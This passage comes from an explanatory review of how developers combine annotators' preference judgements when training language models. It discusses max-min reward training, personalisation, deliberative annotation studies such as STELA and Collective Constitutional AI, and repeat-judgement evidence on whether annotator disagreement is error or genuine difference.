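Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method by instructing GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing. After a language model was trained with that reward model, its answers suited the smaller group better than the untrained model's answers only 45 per cent of the time. Max-min training raised this to 60 per cent, and the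 larger group did no worse.

The results were similar for two other pairs of simulated groups. But there were only 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 also judged the answers. Real annotators are unlikely to divide as neatly as groups simulated with two sets of instructions.

Max-min training is also hard to run. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. It proposes combining the groups' preferences in a later processing step instead.

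Group robust preference optimisation avoids the separate reward models by adapting DPO. Its abbreviation, GRPO, usually refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated method in which the "group" is a set of answers to the same prompt. The robust method trains directly on each group's comparisons and gives more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. But a poor fit doesn't always mean a bad outcome for the group. If a group's members disagree among themselves, no model can fit their comparisons well, and the group may keep getting extra weight however good the model's answers are.

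### Comparing one group's values with another's

The max-min result depends on the absolute size of each group's values, which can't be inferred from comparisons. Suppose we add 1 to each of group B's values, so that they are 1, 2 and 1.6 instead of 0, 1 and 0.6. The differences between the responses are the same, so the Bradley–Terry model would predict the same choices. But the less satisfied group's value is now 1 for x and 0.8 for y, so the max-min objective selects x instead.

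The size of the gaps is also a problem. In Bradley–Terry training, the gap between two responses' scores depends on how consistently annotators choose one over the other. Everyone in group A prefers x to y, so a reward model trained only on group A would keep widening the gap without limit, even if the annotators barely cared which response they got. The values of 1 and 0.8 would have to come from somewhere else, such as ratings, and people may use the same rating scale differently. Halpern and colleagues mention the time annotators take to choose as another possible source, since it can indicate how strongly they feel.

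A developer can rescale each group's values so that its favourite response gets 1 and its least favourite gets 0, as in the table. Adding a constant to all of a group's original values then makes no difference. But rescaling treats a group with a mild preference about wording the same as a group for whom the answer matters a lot.

Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", the amount that a minority loses compared with having a model made for it. In the example, group A loses 0.2 and group B loses nothing if the developer chooses y, while group B loses 1 if the developer chooses x. Adding a constant to group B's values doesn't change these losses, but multiplying the values does. If all of group B's values were a tenth as large, it would lose only 0.1 under x, and choosing x would minimise the largest loss. Someone therefore has to decide how much is at stake for each group, even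 with separate reward models.

### Finding groups from the answers

Developers often don't know which groups their annotators belong to, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the annotators' answers. They start with two reward models and calculate how probable each annotator's choices are under each model. Suppose an annotator made two choices, and the first model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, while the second gives them 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying each model's probabilities gives 0.72 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so they assign the annotator to the first group. After assigning everyone, they retrain each model on its own group's answers and repeat the process.

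In simulations, one method for grouping annotators sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. But the researchers had created two clearly different groups and set the method to look for two. A developer with real annotators wouldn't know how many groups to look for.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) developed a method that builds on the work of Davani and colleagues. They group annotators into clusters, usually three, based on how often each pair agrees on the items both have labelled. They train a model to predict each cluster's labels instead of each person's, which gives it more examples to learn from when some people have labelled very little.

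A study of 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages reports comparisons with and without clustering annotators for 15 of them. Many of the others had so few annotators that each one already formed a cluster. Training a separate model for each cluster and taking a majority vote of the predictions beat training one model on majority labels in 11 of the 15 datasets.

The three largest gains may mostly reflect how poorly the models trained on majority labels did. These gains were for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese and for hate speech in English, where the majority-label models had F1 scores of 23.5, 26.5 and 47.4, averaged over the possible labels. Giving every post the most common label would score about 23.7, 26.5 and 47.5, so the models seem to have learned almost nothing in these cases. Belay and colleagues also scored every method against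 the majority label, so their results don't show how well the clusters preserved minority views. A cluster doesn't have to match a social position either, since its members may share only a habit of choosing "neutral" when in doubt.

A developer can also try to represent the groups without assigning anyone to them, by training a set of reward models calibrated to the population. In a calibrated set, the share of models that score one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For x, y and z, this happens only if sixty per cent of the models rank the responses x, y, z and forty per cent rank them y, z, x, which are the rankings of groups A and B.

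Other cases are ambiguous, such as when annotators are evenly split on every pair of responses. Half of them might rank the responses x, y, z and the other half z, y, x, which makes y everybody's second choice and a natural compromise. But the splits would be the same if half ranked them y, x, z and the other half z, x, y, and then the natural compromise would be x. A set of models could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still lead to the wrong compromise.

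The developer needs several answers from the same person to tell these cases apart. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result about objectives that favour the worse off. With only one comparison from each annotator, a developer can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population and how common each type is. Linking each person's answers can therefore be valuable even if the developer never asks about gender or class.

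### Small groups

Critics object that estimates for small groups are too noisy to use. If a group is evenly split on a comparison and the developer asks five of its members, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that at least four will give the same answer. Over hundreds of comparisons, the group would often appear to hold strong views it doesn't have.

Max-min training can make this worse because it optimizes for whichever group has the lowest estimated score. Suppose twenty groups are equally satisfied and the developer's estimates for them are equally noisy. The lowest estimate will be too low by nearly two standard errors on average, so the developer will train the model to help a group that is no worse off than the others.

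The usual remedy is to combine a small group's answers with everyone else's until the group has enough of its own. Suppose four out of five members of a group prefer x, compared with half of all annotators. The developer might represent the overall view by adding twenty answers to the group's five, ten of them for x, which changes the estimate from 80 per cent to 14/25, or 56 per cent. If 80 out of 100 members preferred x, the same calculation would give 90/120, or 75 per cent. Jury learning similarly uses other people's ratings to help predict those of someone who has given few.

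This remedy brings back some pooling. If the small group does have a distinctive view, the developer will underestimate how distinctive it is until more of its members answer. That is still better than majority labels, which would leave the view out however many members answered, as long as they remained a minority.

### Annotators' privacy

Annotator-level data can also reveal who the annotators are. The dataset used for jury learning recorded seven characteristics of each of its 17,280 annotators, including gender, race, politics, age and whether religion was important to them. Even with only three possible answers for each characteristic, there would be 2,187 combinations, with an average of about eight people in each. Some combinations are much rarer than others, so a colleague who knew a few facts about an annotator might be able to identify her and see how toxic she had found each of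 the 20 or more comments she rated.

The risk of being identified is greatest for members of small groups, whose views separation should protect. A developer could publish each judgement with only an anonymous annotator number, as in the African-language datasets that Belay and colleagues used, and let other researchers infer clusters from the judgements. But outsiders could not then check how women or immigrants had judged an item. The developer could instead keep personal details private and publish totals for groups above a certain size. This protects people better but leaves out the smallest groups.

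### Personalised models

Keeping groups separate may seem to lead to a separate model for each user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for this on the grounds that averaging serves a typical user who may not exist. In the example, giving x to group A and y to group B would give everyone a response they value at 1. Group A would gain 0.2 compared with giving everyone y, and nobody would lose.

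The simplest way to personalise a model is to put a description of the user's preferences, or some of her past conversations, into the prompt. This requires no further training, but the prompt can hold only so much, and Gârbacea thinks prompting changes a model's style more easily than its reasoning. A developer can also train a small set of extra parameters for each user and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Gârbacea cites a system that can serve thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. A third approach splits the reward model into a shared part and a part specific to each user, so the developer doesn't have to learn from scratch that a particular user dislikes false statements.

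Gârbacea also cites improvements of 15 to 30 per cent over models without personalisation on LaMP, a set of tests with tasks such as writing a headline in a particular author's style. These results show that models can adapt to individuals, but not that personalisation can resolve disputes over values. A new user also has no history to learn from, so the developer still needs a default answer, and choosing it raises the same questions about how to combine judgements.

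Personalisation works best when an answer affects only the person who asked for it, but a joke about immigrants may spread well beyond the user who requested it. Gârbacea therefore proposes that developers freely personalise tone, format and level of detail, but keep factual accuracy and protections for other people the same for everyone. They could personalise answers on value-laden topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Many contested prompts would fall into this last category. Before applying these limits, someone has to decide whether a joke harms third parties, which may be what groups A and B disagree about.

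Personalisation also requires developers to learn a lot about their users. Gârbacea warns that a model could infer a user's politics, health or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences, and could use that information to manipulate them. The proposed safeguards include collecting less data, training on users' own devices, and letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

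### Hearing only one's own side

The most serious objection to personalised models is that people may hear only views they already hold. Sen's examples show why this matters, although he wasn't writing about chatbots. A model personalised to the views of the rural Indian women who reported no unfairness might have repeated the belief that helped hide the inequality.

Gârbacea replies that a single model for everyone has the opposite problem, and cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Gârbacea wants personalised models to expose users to a range of views, and points out that many people don't want to be trapped in a filter bubble. A model could respect that preference along with users' other preferences.

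If a developer keeps each group's judgements separate, the model could tell users where the groups disagree. When a user in group A asks a contested question, the model could give the answer that group A's annotators preferred and add that group B's annotators preferred a different one. It couldn't explain why they did, because the annotators recorded only their choices.

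## The case for having annotators explain or discuss their judgements before they are combined

A developer can learn things from an annotator's reasons that are not clear from the annotator's choice alone. In the village clinic example, the others changed their minds when the farmer told them about the floods, which they could not have learned from his ballot even if it had "farmer" written at the top. People who want annotators to explain or discuss their judgements think labels have the same limitation, whether they are pooled or kept separate. The labels record what people chose, and perhaps who they were, but not the reasons that people in other positions would need to examine.

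An annotator's reason can also show which claim they are making. If the tradeswoman who marks down the reply about becoming an electrician writes that it demeans people like her, others can reread the reply and check whether it does.

Arzberger and colleagues (2024) argue that people need help to work out what their values are in a particular situation. Two people may share a value but interpret it differently, pursue it by different means, or give it different weight against other values. Suppose two annotators who oppose hate speech both mark a remark about immigrants as acceptable. One may think it isn't hate speech, while the other thinks it is but cares more about free speech, and their identical labels wouldn't show this difference.

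Sen and Anderson also expected people to learn from one another's reasons, but the main studies of this approach in AI build on other work. Arzberger and colleagues draw on feminist theory, including Harding's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combines social choice theory with deliberative democracy, which emphasises exchanging reasons before a decision. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) uses research on deliberation and on involving communities in design. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses grounded theory, which builds categories from data instead of choosing them beforehand. None of these studies bases its method on Sen's argument, so using that argument to interpret their results goes beyond what they claim.

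### Explaining a fairness rating

The simplest procedure is to ask annotators to explain their own ratings. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this with 30 crowdworkers on Prolific in *Label from Somewhere*. They call it reflexive annotating, after social researchers' practice of examining how their own position affects their findings.

Their tool adapts a "social identity map" made for such researchers. Workers first gave their ethnicity and gender and said whether they were disabled. They then noted how each had helped or hindered them in areas such as education, work and relationships. Next, they rated the fairness of a skincare advertisement and a job advertisement, shown in random order. The job advertisement asked for a youthful graduate with native English, and encouraged women to apply because of their supposed talent for multitasking. Afterwards, workers went back to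 each text, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and briefly explained how.

The workers took 32 minutes on average, ranging from 10 to 67, and earned £9 an hour. Five of them later agreed to an hour-long interview.

The explanations showed that the relevant part of a person's identity can change from one text to the next. One Black woman tagged a passage in the job advertisement with her gender and one in the skincare advertisement with her ethnicity. A dataset that listed both characteristics would not show which one mattered for which passage. Other workers judged on behalf of people unlike themselves. One man had never been turned down for a job because the employer wanted a woman, but said he could easily imagine how that would feel.

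Some explanations showed that workers had answered a different question from the one asked. Two women reacted to an advertisement that promised customers skin of "flawless fairness". One said the phrase made her feel good because she was unhappy with how her skin looked. The other took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Both described how the advertisement made them feel, not whether it treated people fairly.

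Explaining also led some workers to reconsider. One had called the job advertisement "very fair", but then pointed out that asking for native speakers could exclude bilingual people with perfect English. The tool asked for ratings before explanations, so a developer who kept only this worker's first rating would have recorded a judgement she no longer seemed to hold.

Workers also found parts of the task upsetting. One man said that remembering his childhood could be emotional, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing personal details until she was reassured about what would happen to them. Some workers wrote very little, and one worker's whole reflection was the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as workers choosing not to put in more effort, but they interviewed only five workers, so some of the others may have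 been confused.

A qualitative study of 30 people can show what such explanations may contain, but not how common each kind is among annotators. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether the tool made people think more carefully or whether rereading the texts would have done as much. The first two steps may also have primed workers to mention ethnicity, gender and disability. The researchers chose texts with obvious cues about gender. They also did not train a model on the answers, so they could not test whether the explanations improve one.

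Someone applying Sen's test can still use the tool to learn which position an annotator thinks she judged from and which words she was responding to, neither of which a click records.

### Discussion within one community

In STELA, a Google DeepMind project, researchers had 44 people discuss their judgements in groups. The participants were recruited from four communities in the United States: women, Latinas and Latinos, African Americans, and Southeast Asians. Each community met separately, in two online sessions with different participants.

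Experts first listed themes in hateful speech about each community. A language model used these themes to write conversations between a user and a chatbot, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones. Before meeting, participants rated how appropriate each conversation was on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. A moderator then led a 90-minute discussion, and participants rated each conversation again without seeing one another's ratings. Two researchers turned the comments into rules and merged similar ones, and experts checked the rules against what participants had said. The final set had 38 rules.

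In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate in computer science. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, the chatbot replies that the user is no longer considered underprivileged. One participant worried that this reply could discourage someone from pursuing higher education. Another wanted the chatbot to say it couldn't tell and to suggest somewhere better able to assess the user's situation. The developer would have learned from a low rating that the answer was bad, but not how to improve it.

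Bergman and colleagues sorted the rules by topic and compared them with rules that developers had written for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21 per cent of the topics in STELA's rules and 4 per cent in Sparrow's, and did not appear in the other two sets. Rules about avoiding harm made up 11 per cent of STELA's set and between 31 and 73 per cent of the developers' sets. The choice of conversations probably explains part of the difference. Participants who have just read a chatbot's remarks about their own community are likely to ask for impartiality and unlikely to bring up the long-term risks that some of Claude's rules address.

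The researchers left out much of the discussion when they turned it into rules. When a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote a provisional rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. The rule doesn't show how many people agreed or which answer prompted it. The researchers took notes separately and kept any rule that either of them had found, so a rule could be based on one person's comment. Since the communities also met separately, nobody from one community could question another's reasons. Bergman and colleagues noted possible conflicts between rules but did not decide which should take priority.

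CALMA gives researchers less control over what people discuss. Soni and colleagues asked 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 15 professionals from India to chat with a model set up as a history tutor, then label its answers in their own words. All the students labelled the same passage about Thanksgiving, and their labels ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased". Both groups often wrote "bias", which a developer who merged the labels by counting words would have mistaken for agreement. The professionals were more concerned with religious and colonial bias, and the students with race and cultural framing.

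The two groups then met separately to agree on which qualities mattered most in a history tutor. One participant had learned at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press, and only later that Korea and China had printing technology long before him. People who heard this could ask when a tutor should look beyond the West, a question they would not have found in any of the labels.

The students settled on six qualities and the professionals on eleven. These lists name the qualities to measure, but not how much of each a model should have. Two people can agree that "cultural context" matters even if one wants more about the Cherokee in an answer and the other wants less. One participant found it hard to separate the two questions, because people notice a quality when they have a view about how much of it there should be.

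### Statements that opposing groups accept

When communities meet separately, a developer doesn't learn what people who disagree might both accept. Huang and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, looked for this common ground by holding a public vote on how a chatbot should behave. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the United States population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Everyone voted in the same process, but they didn't discuss the statements with each other.

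The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. An algorithm then mapped participants by how similarly they had voted and divided them into two groups. These groups reflect shared opinions and may not match any social position. The researchers decided not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy.

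Each statement got a score called group-aware consensus, found by multiplying together the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

Here is how two invented statements would score if the groups were A and B from the contested prompt, with sixty and forty members.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
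| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 75% | 100% | 85% | 0.75 |
| Second | 100% | 65% | 86% | 0.65 |

Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the first statement would pass and the second would fail, although more people agree with the second. If the same share of each group agrees with a statement, that share has to be about 85 per cent for the statement to pass.

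*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, since the larger group can't impose a statement that most of the smaller group rejects. But it protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. If a tenth of the people in each group oppose a statement because it would harm them, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the statement still passes.

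The researchers reworded the successful statements as instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public vote and one from Anthropic. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for stereotypes. It reflected Americans' opinions slightly less well across the whole political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

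People who chatted with both models found no clear difference in helpfulness. The models' harm scores differed by 22 points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper calls this measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. None of the tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution.

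One participant wanted the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another wanted it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Any chatbot for the public will encounter this conflict, but the scoring rule excluded both statements because neither had enough support in both groups. The researchers also gave every principle the same weight and left the model to handle conflicts between principles. Without the participants' reasons, a developer can't tell whether the two sides would have accepted a compromise. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce a more reflective public voice.

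### A model that drafts a group's statement

Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine in 2024 to write compromises for divided groups. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication inspired the system and its name. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One language model then drafts several group statements, and another predicts how far the participants would endorse each. The participants criticise a draft, and the system revises it. They exchange text with the system instead of talking to each other.

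*Habermolt* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study rated the system's statements above those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent preferred the system's statements, which also took account of dissenting views. The lead is modest, and people may prefer a statement because it is well written.

People can also endorse a group statement without sharing the values it expresses. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. The final statement can therefore omit how strongly each person holds a view, and why. The same paper suggests that the system could instead report where a group agrees and where it still disagrees. That would suit contested prompts better, because a developer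 would know what remained to be decided.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes two criticisms. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and points out that Habermas didn't make consensus the goal. Palomo Hernández argues that the designers' choices, including how the system combines people's views, build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. The second criticism matters especially for annotation, because if a system picks drafts by predicting how much people will endorse them, someone has to decide how to combine the predictions for different people. Discussion was supposed to make that problem easier.

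*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system looks for common ground among people who are already informed, and does not inform them itself. If the farmer forgot to mention the floods, the system might find a well-worded consensus for building the clinic by the river.

### What explanation and discussion cost

In the fairness study, 32 minutes at £9 an hour comes to £4.80 per worker, or £2.40 per text. At that rate, adding explanations to the million judgements in the earlier four-group estimate would bring the cost to £2.4 million and take about 270,000 hours. Workers would need to describe their identity only once, so the cost per text would fall if each worker judged more texts, but judging more texts could also bring back more painful memories.

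Arzberger and colleagues reply that developers could reserve the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases. Discussion can also be good value if it produces rules that apply to many prompts. STELA paid its participants about $6,600 in total for discussions that led to 38 rules, although the moderator's, experts' and researchers' time would add a lot to the cost.

No one yet knows whether such rules make a model better. Unlike STELA and CALMA, Collective Constitutional AI led to a trained chatbot, but its participants voted without discussion. The chatbot's lower bias scores are therefore evidence for public input, but not for deliberation.

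Newer projects try to spread the work further. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, in which community members and experts together create the categories and judgements for testing healthcare chatbots. *Habermolt* points out that AI mediators save the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving people AI representatives that deliberate for them. That would save effort, but a farmer's representative can mention the floods only if he has told it about them, and a shopkeeper who leaves the discussion to hers may never hear the reason that would have changed her mind. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed ten OpenAI-funded projects on public input in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, and would prefer other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

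### Conformity and confidence

People who agree after a discussion may have learned something or may simply have given in. In the jury theorem example, a majority of five independent annotators was wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If the first to speak always persuaded the other four, the group would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, as often as a single annotator, even though its answers would be unanimous. Discussion helps if the persuasive person is the one who has seen the coin, but we can't tell from the final answers alone whether she had seen it.

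Developers can partly address conformity by collecting private judgements both before and after the discussion, as STELA and CALMA did. The first set is independent, and comparing the two shows who changed their mind. If people also explain why, the developer can check whether they learned something new or only found out that they were outnumbered. Neither the STELA article nor the CALMA paper reports how much people's answers changed, so we can't tell from them how much people conformed.

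Asking for agreement is likely to increase the pressure. CALMA asked its participants to reach a consensus, but STELA did not. The MIT students in CALMA found that discussion helped them reach one, while the Indian professionals were split. Some said they had too little time, and others admitted they were inflexible. Twelve professionals met online and lost time to technical problems, while six students met in person, so the difference may have little to do with culture.

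Some people are also less confident about speaking up than others. Soni and colleagues, who had too many men in both of their groups, warn that discussions can reproduce the power relations of wider society. They suggest smaller sessions for people with particular experiences, with experts to help bring out marginalised views. A moderator can make sure everyone gets a turn to speak, as STELA's did.

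Separate meetings may let people describe an insult without first having to convince someone who sees nothing wrong with it. But if nobody outside the community ever hears their reasons, the meetings can't produce the trans-positional view that Sen wanted. A developer could have each group meet alone and then exchange anonymous written reasons with the others. This would help people who dislike arguing in public, though it would favour those who write well. One worker in the fairness study thought her approval of a passage was obvious, so she didn't mention it. A developer could easily mistake a short answer like hers for a weak opinion.

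### Invented reasons

An annotator who has to give a reason may make one up, either to make a quick choice look respectable or to say what she guesses the researchers want to hear. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their workers seemed to be putting on a performance. Even a sincere explanation can be misleading. One worker wrote mainly about people too poor to afford luxury skincare, but tagged the passage with her gender. A developer who relied on the tag would have misunderstood her objection.

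A reason can be useful even if the annotator thought of it after making the judgement. If an advertisement requires native English, it excludes fluent bilingual people whether or not this was what first bothered the worker who mentioned it, and anyone can check the requirement by reading the advertisement. Invented reasons do more harm when a developer uses them to explain why groups disagree. If annotators in group B say that response x insults them but really dislike its length, removing the insult won't satisfy them. The developer could test the explanation by showing group B an equally long version of x without the words they objected to.

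## Is disagreement between annotators information or error?

How a developer should combine annotators' judgements depends partly on why the annotators disagree. If they mostly make mistakes, the developer should pool their judgements so that the mistakes cancel out. If people in different social positions have reached different considered views, pooling discards information about how their views differ.

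Asking the same annotators again helps tell these cases apart. Take the earlier example, in which 60 per cent of the answers about a pair of responses favour *a*. If every annotator is torn and picks *a* six times in ten, two different annotators agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, and an annotator asked again two weeks later repeats her own answer equally often. If instead 60 per cent of annotators are firmly for *a* and 40 per cent firmly against, two different annotators still agree 52 per cent of the time, but each annotator repeats her own answer every time.

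Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Let q be the chance that a particular annotator gives a particular answer to a yes-or-no question. Then, on average,

disagreement between two people = one person's disagreement with herself + 2 × the variance of q

where the variance measures how much q differs from one annotator to the next. If everyone has the same q, the variance is zero and people disagree with themselves as often as with each other. The gap between the two rates therefore shows how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

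Two other predictions are harder to test. Clearer instructions should reduce mistakes, and an annotator with a considered view should be able to explain it.

### Asking the same people twice

Researchers rarely ask annotators to judge the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics publications and found only 56 relevant ones that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. In most of the studies that gave enough detail, annotators answered the repeated questions within the same session, when they might have remembered their earlier answers.

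Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers in the United States label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. In a separate experiment, reported in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 people who spoke both German and English whether 96 short texts were hateful, then asked them again two to eight weeks later.

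| Task | Disagreed with each other | Disagreed with themselves | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 |
| Does a word refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 |
| Is the text hateful? (bilingual annotators) | 35.8% | 25.5% | 10.3 |

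In the hate speech experiment, stable differences between people account for 10.3 of the 35.8 points of disagreement, or about 29 per cent. The other 71 per cent is no more than the disagreement between people's answers and their own earlier answers. For offensive language, stable differences account for about 19 per cent. These estimates are rough because both experiments were small and the researchers chose the items in the four-task experiment because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Even so, a developer who treated every disagreement as a difference between considered views would often be wrong.

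The largest gap was for the question about whether one sentence follows from another, which sounds like a matter of logic. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected stable differences to be more common in the social tasks, such as judging offence, but did not find this. They had also hoped that the items with high self-agreement and low agreement between people would be the subjective ones. But the two trained researchers who labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward often disagreed, and their labels did not match the pattern of agreement. It is therefore safer to use repeat judgements to make an estimate for a whole dataset than to classify a single item.

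People in the hate speech experiment were also less consistent with their own earlier answers on the texts they disagreed about with each other. The correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.62. One annotator passed every attention check but repeated only 20 per cent of their answers, far fewer than random clicking would produce. Majority labels from the two rounds matched 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for individuals' labels. This would be expected if many individual errors cancel out, but a majority label that always leaves out the same minority would be stable too.

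Preferences between AI responses seem no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier, without seeing their original choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Because the researchers found slight preferences very inconsistent, they tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response much better.

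Other kinds of judgement are more stable. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators rated images again after five months. Their new ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, compared with about 0.67 between different annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of 0.445. These annotators seem to have had steady but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

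Agreement can also depend on when annotators do the work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) compared agreement on tweets by how far apart in time annotators had labelled them. Agreement beyond chance was 0.98 when everyone labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Tweet length made almost no difference. Fatigue, drifting standards, or conferring between annotators who worked at the same time could explain the gap, and none of these would be a difference in values.

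### Changing one's answer without making a mistake

An annotator who answers the same question differently the second time has not necessarily made an error. She may be evenly torn, for example over a joke she finds both funny and cruel, so either answer honestly reflects half of what she thinks. She may also have learned something between the two answers, as the shopkeeper did when the farmer mentioned the floods.

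*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) examines a reader who repeatedly labelled the function of each passage in a set of ancient texts. In two of the texts, the reader seldom began a function at the same passage twice, but began it one passage earlier or later about twice as often as chance would predict. The paper argues that a changed label can be a second legitimate reading. One reader of ancient literature is weak evidence about annotators in general, but the pattern is hard to attribute to carelessness, which would have scattered the changes at random.

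This may help to reconcile the repeat judgements with a finding that seems to contradict them. An analysis of disputed examples in two preference datasets, cited by Xu and colleagues, attributed fewer than a quarter of the disputes to pure annotation error. That analysis examined why annotators disagreed, whereas repeat judgements measure whether people stick to their answers. If a prompt is vague and two responses interpret it differently, an annotator may have a good reason to prefer either and choose differently next week. A developer gains little by recording her choice as the view from her social position, but could learn from it that the prompt is vague.

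### Clearer instructions

Annotators agree more when developers give them more precise instructions. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement about hateful posts. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) reports a smaller effect in a pilot study with 24 annotators. Some judged comments using the definition in Malta's criminal code, while others answered narrower questions, such as whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority. Agreement beyond chance was 0.54 with the legal definition and 0.69 with the questions.

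Practice in pairs can have a similar effect. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), researchers recruited people who knew Myanmar's politics well but were not necessarily experts on hate speech. Both members of each pair labelled the same posts, and average agreement rose from 68.75 per cent to 93 per cent by the fourth round. Percentage agreement can overstate annotators' consistency when hate speech is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will nearly always agree.

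Annotators can agree more when they score the same texts a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores for one set of texts had almost no positive correlation. When two of them scored the set again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.678, and each agreed more with the other than with her own earlier scores. They may have settled on a shared idea of the scale. But the researchers had deliberately included texts with large initial differences, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second try whatever caused them.

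All this fits the view that much disagreement is error, but guidelines can also make people set aside views they still hold. The developer could check by asking annotators for their own opinions after they finish applying the guidelines. They should still agree if they had merely misunderstood the question, whereas a return of the old disagreement would mean the guidelines had only hidden it.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a cautionary story about researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get high agreement between their annotators and succeeded, but the annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

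### Separating mistakes from valid differences

Kraus and Kroll, who work at the technology company Cisco, propose that developers start by asking what kind of task they have set. They use three categories:

- **Manifest content** can be read off the surface, such as how many times a name appears in a document. There is one right answer, so disagreement is noise.
- **Latent pattern content** can be defined well in guidelines but leaves room for reasonable disagreement, as when a photograph is blurred enough to show either of two things.
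- **Latent projective content** requires people to use their own beliefs and experience, for example to decide whether a remark is sexist. Here they want developers to keep disagreement and analyse it.

They accept that some disagreement in a subjective task is noise, since people still get tired and misread instructions. To reduce it, they recommend practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies in which the researcher checks whether a clearer task would remove each disagreement. They warn against trying to define a vague concept exhaustively. They also want developers to recruit enough people who resemble the eventual users.

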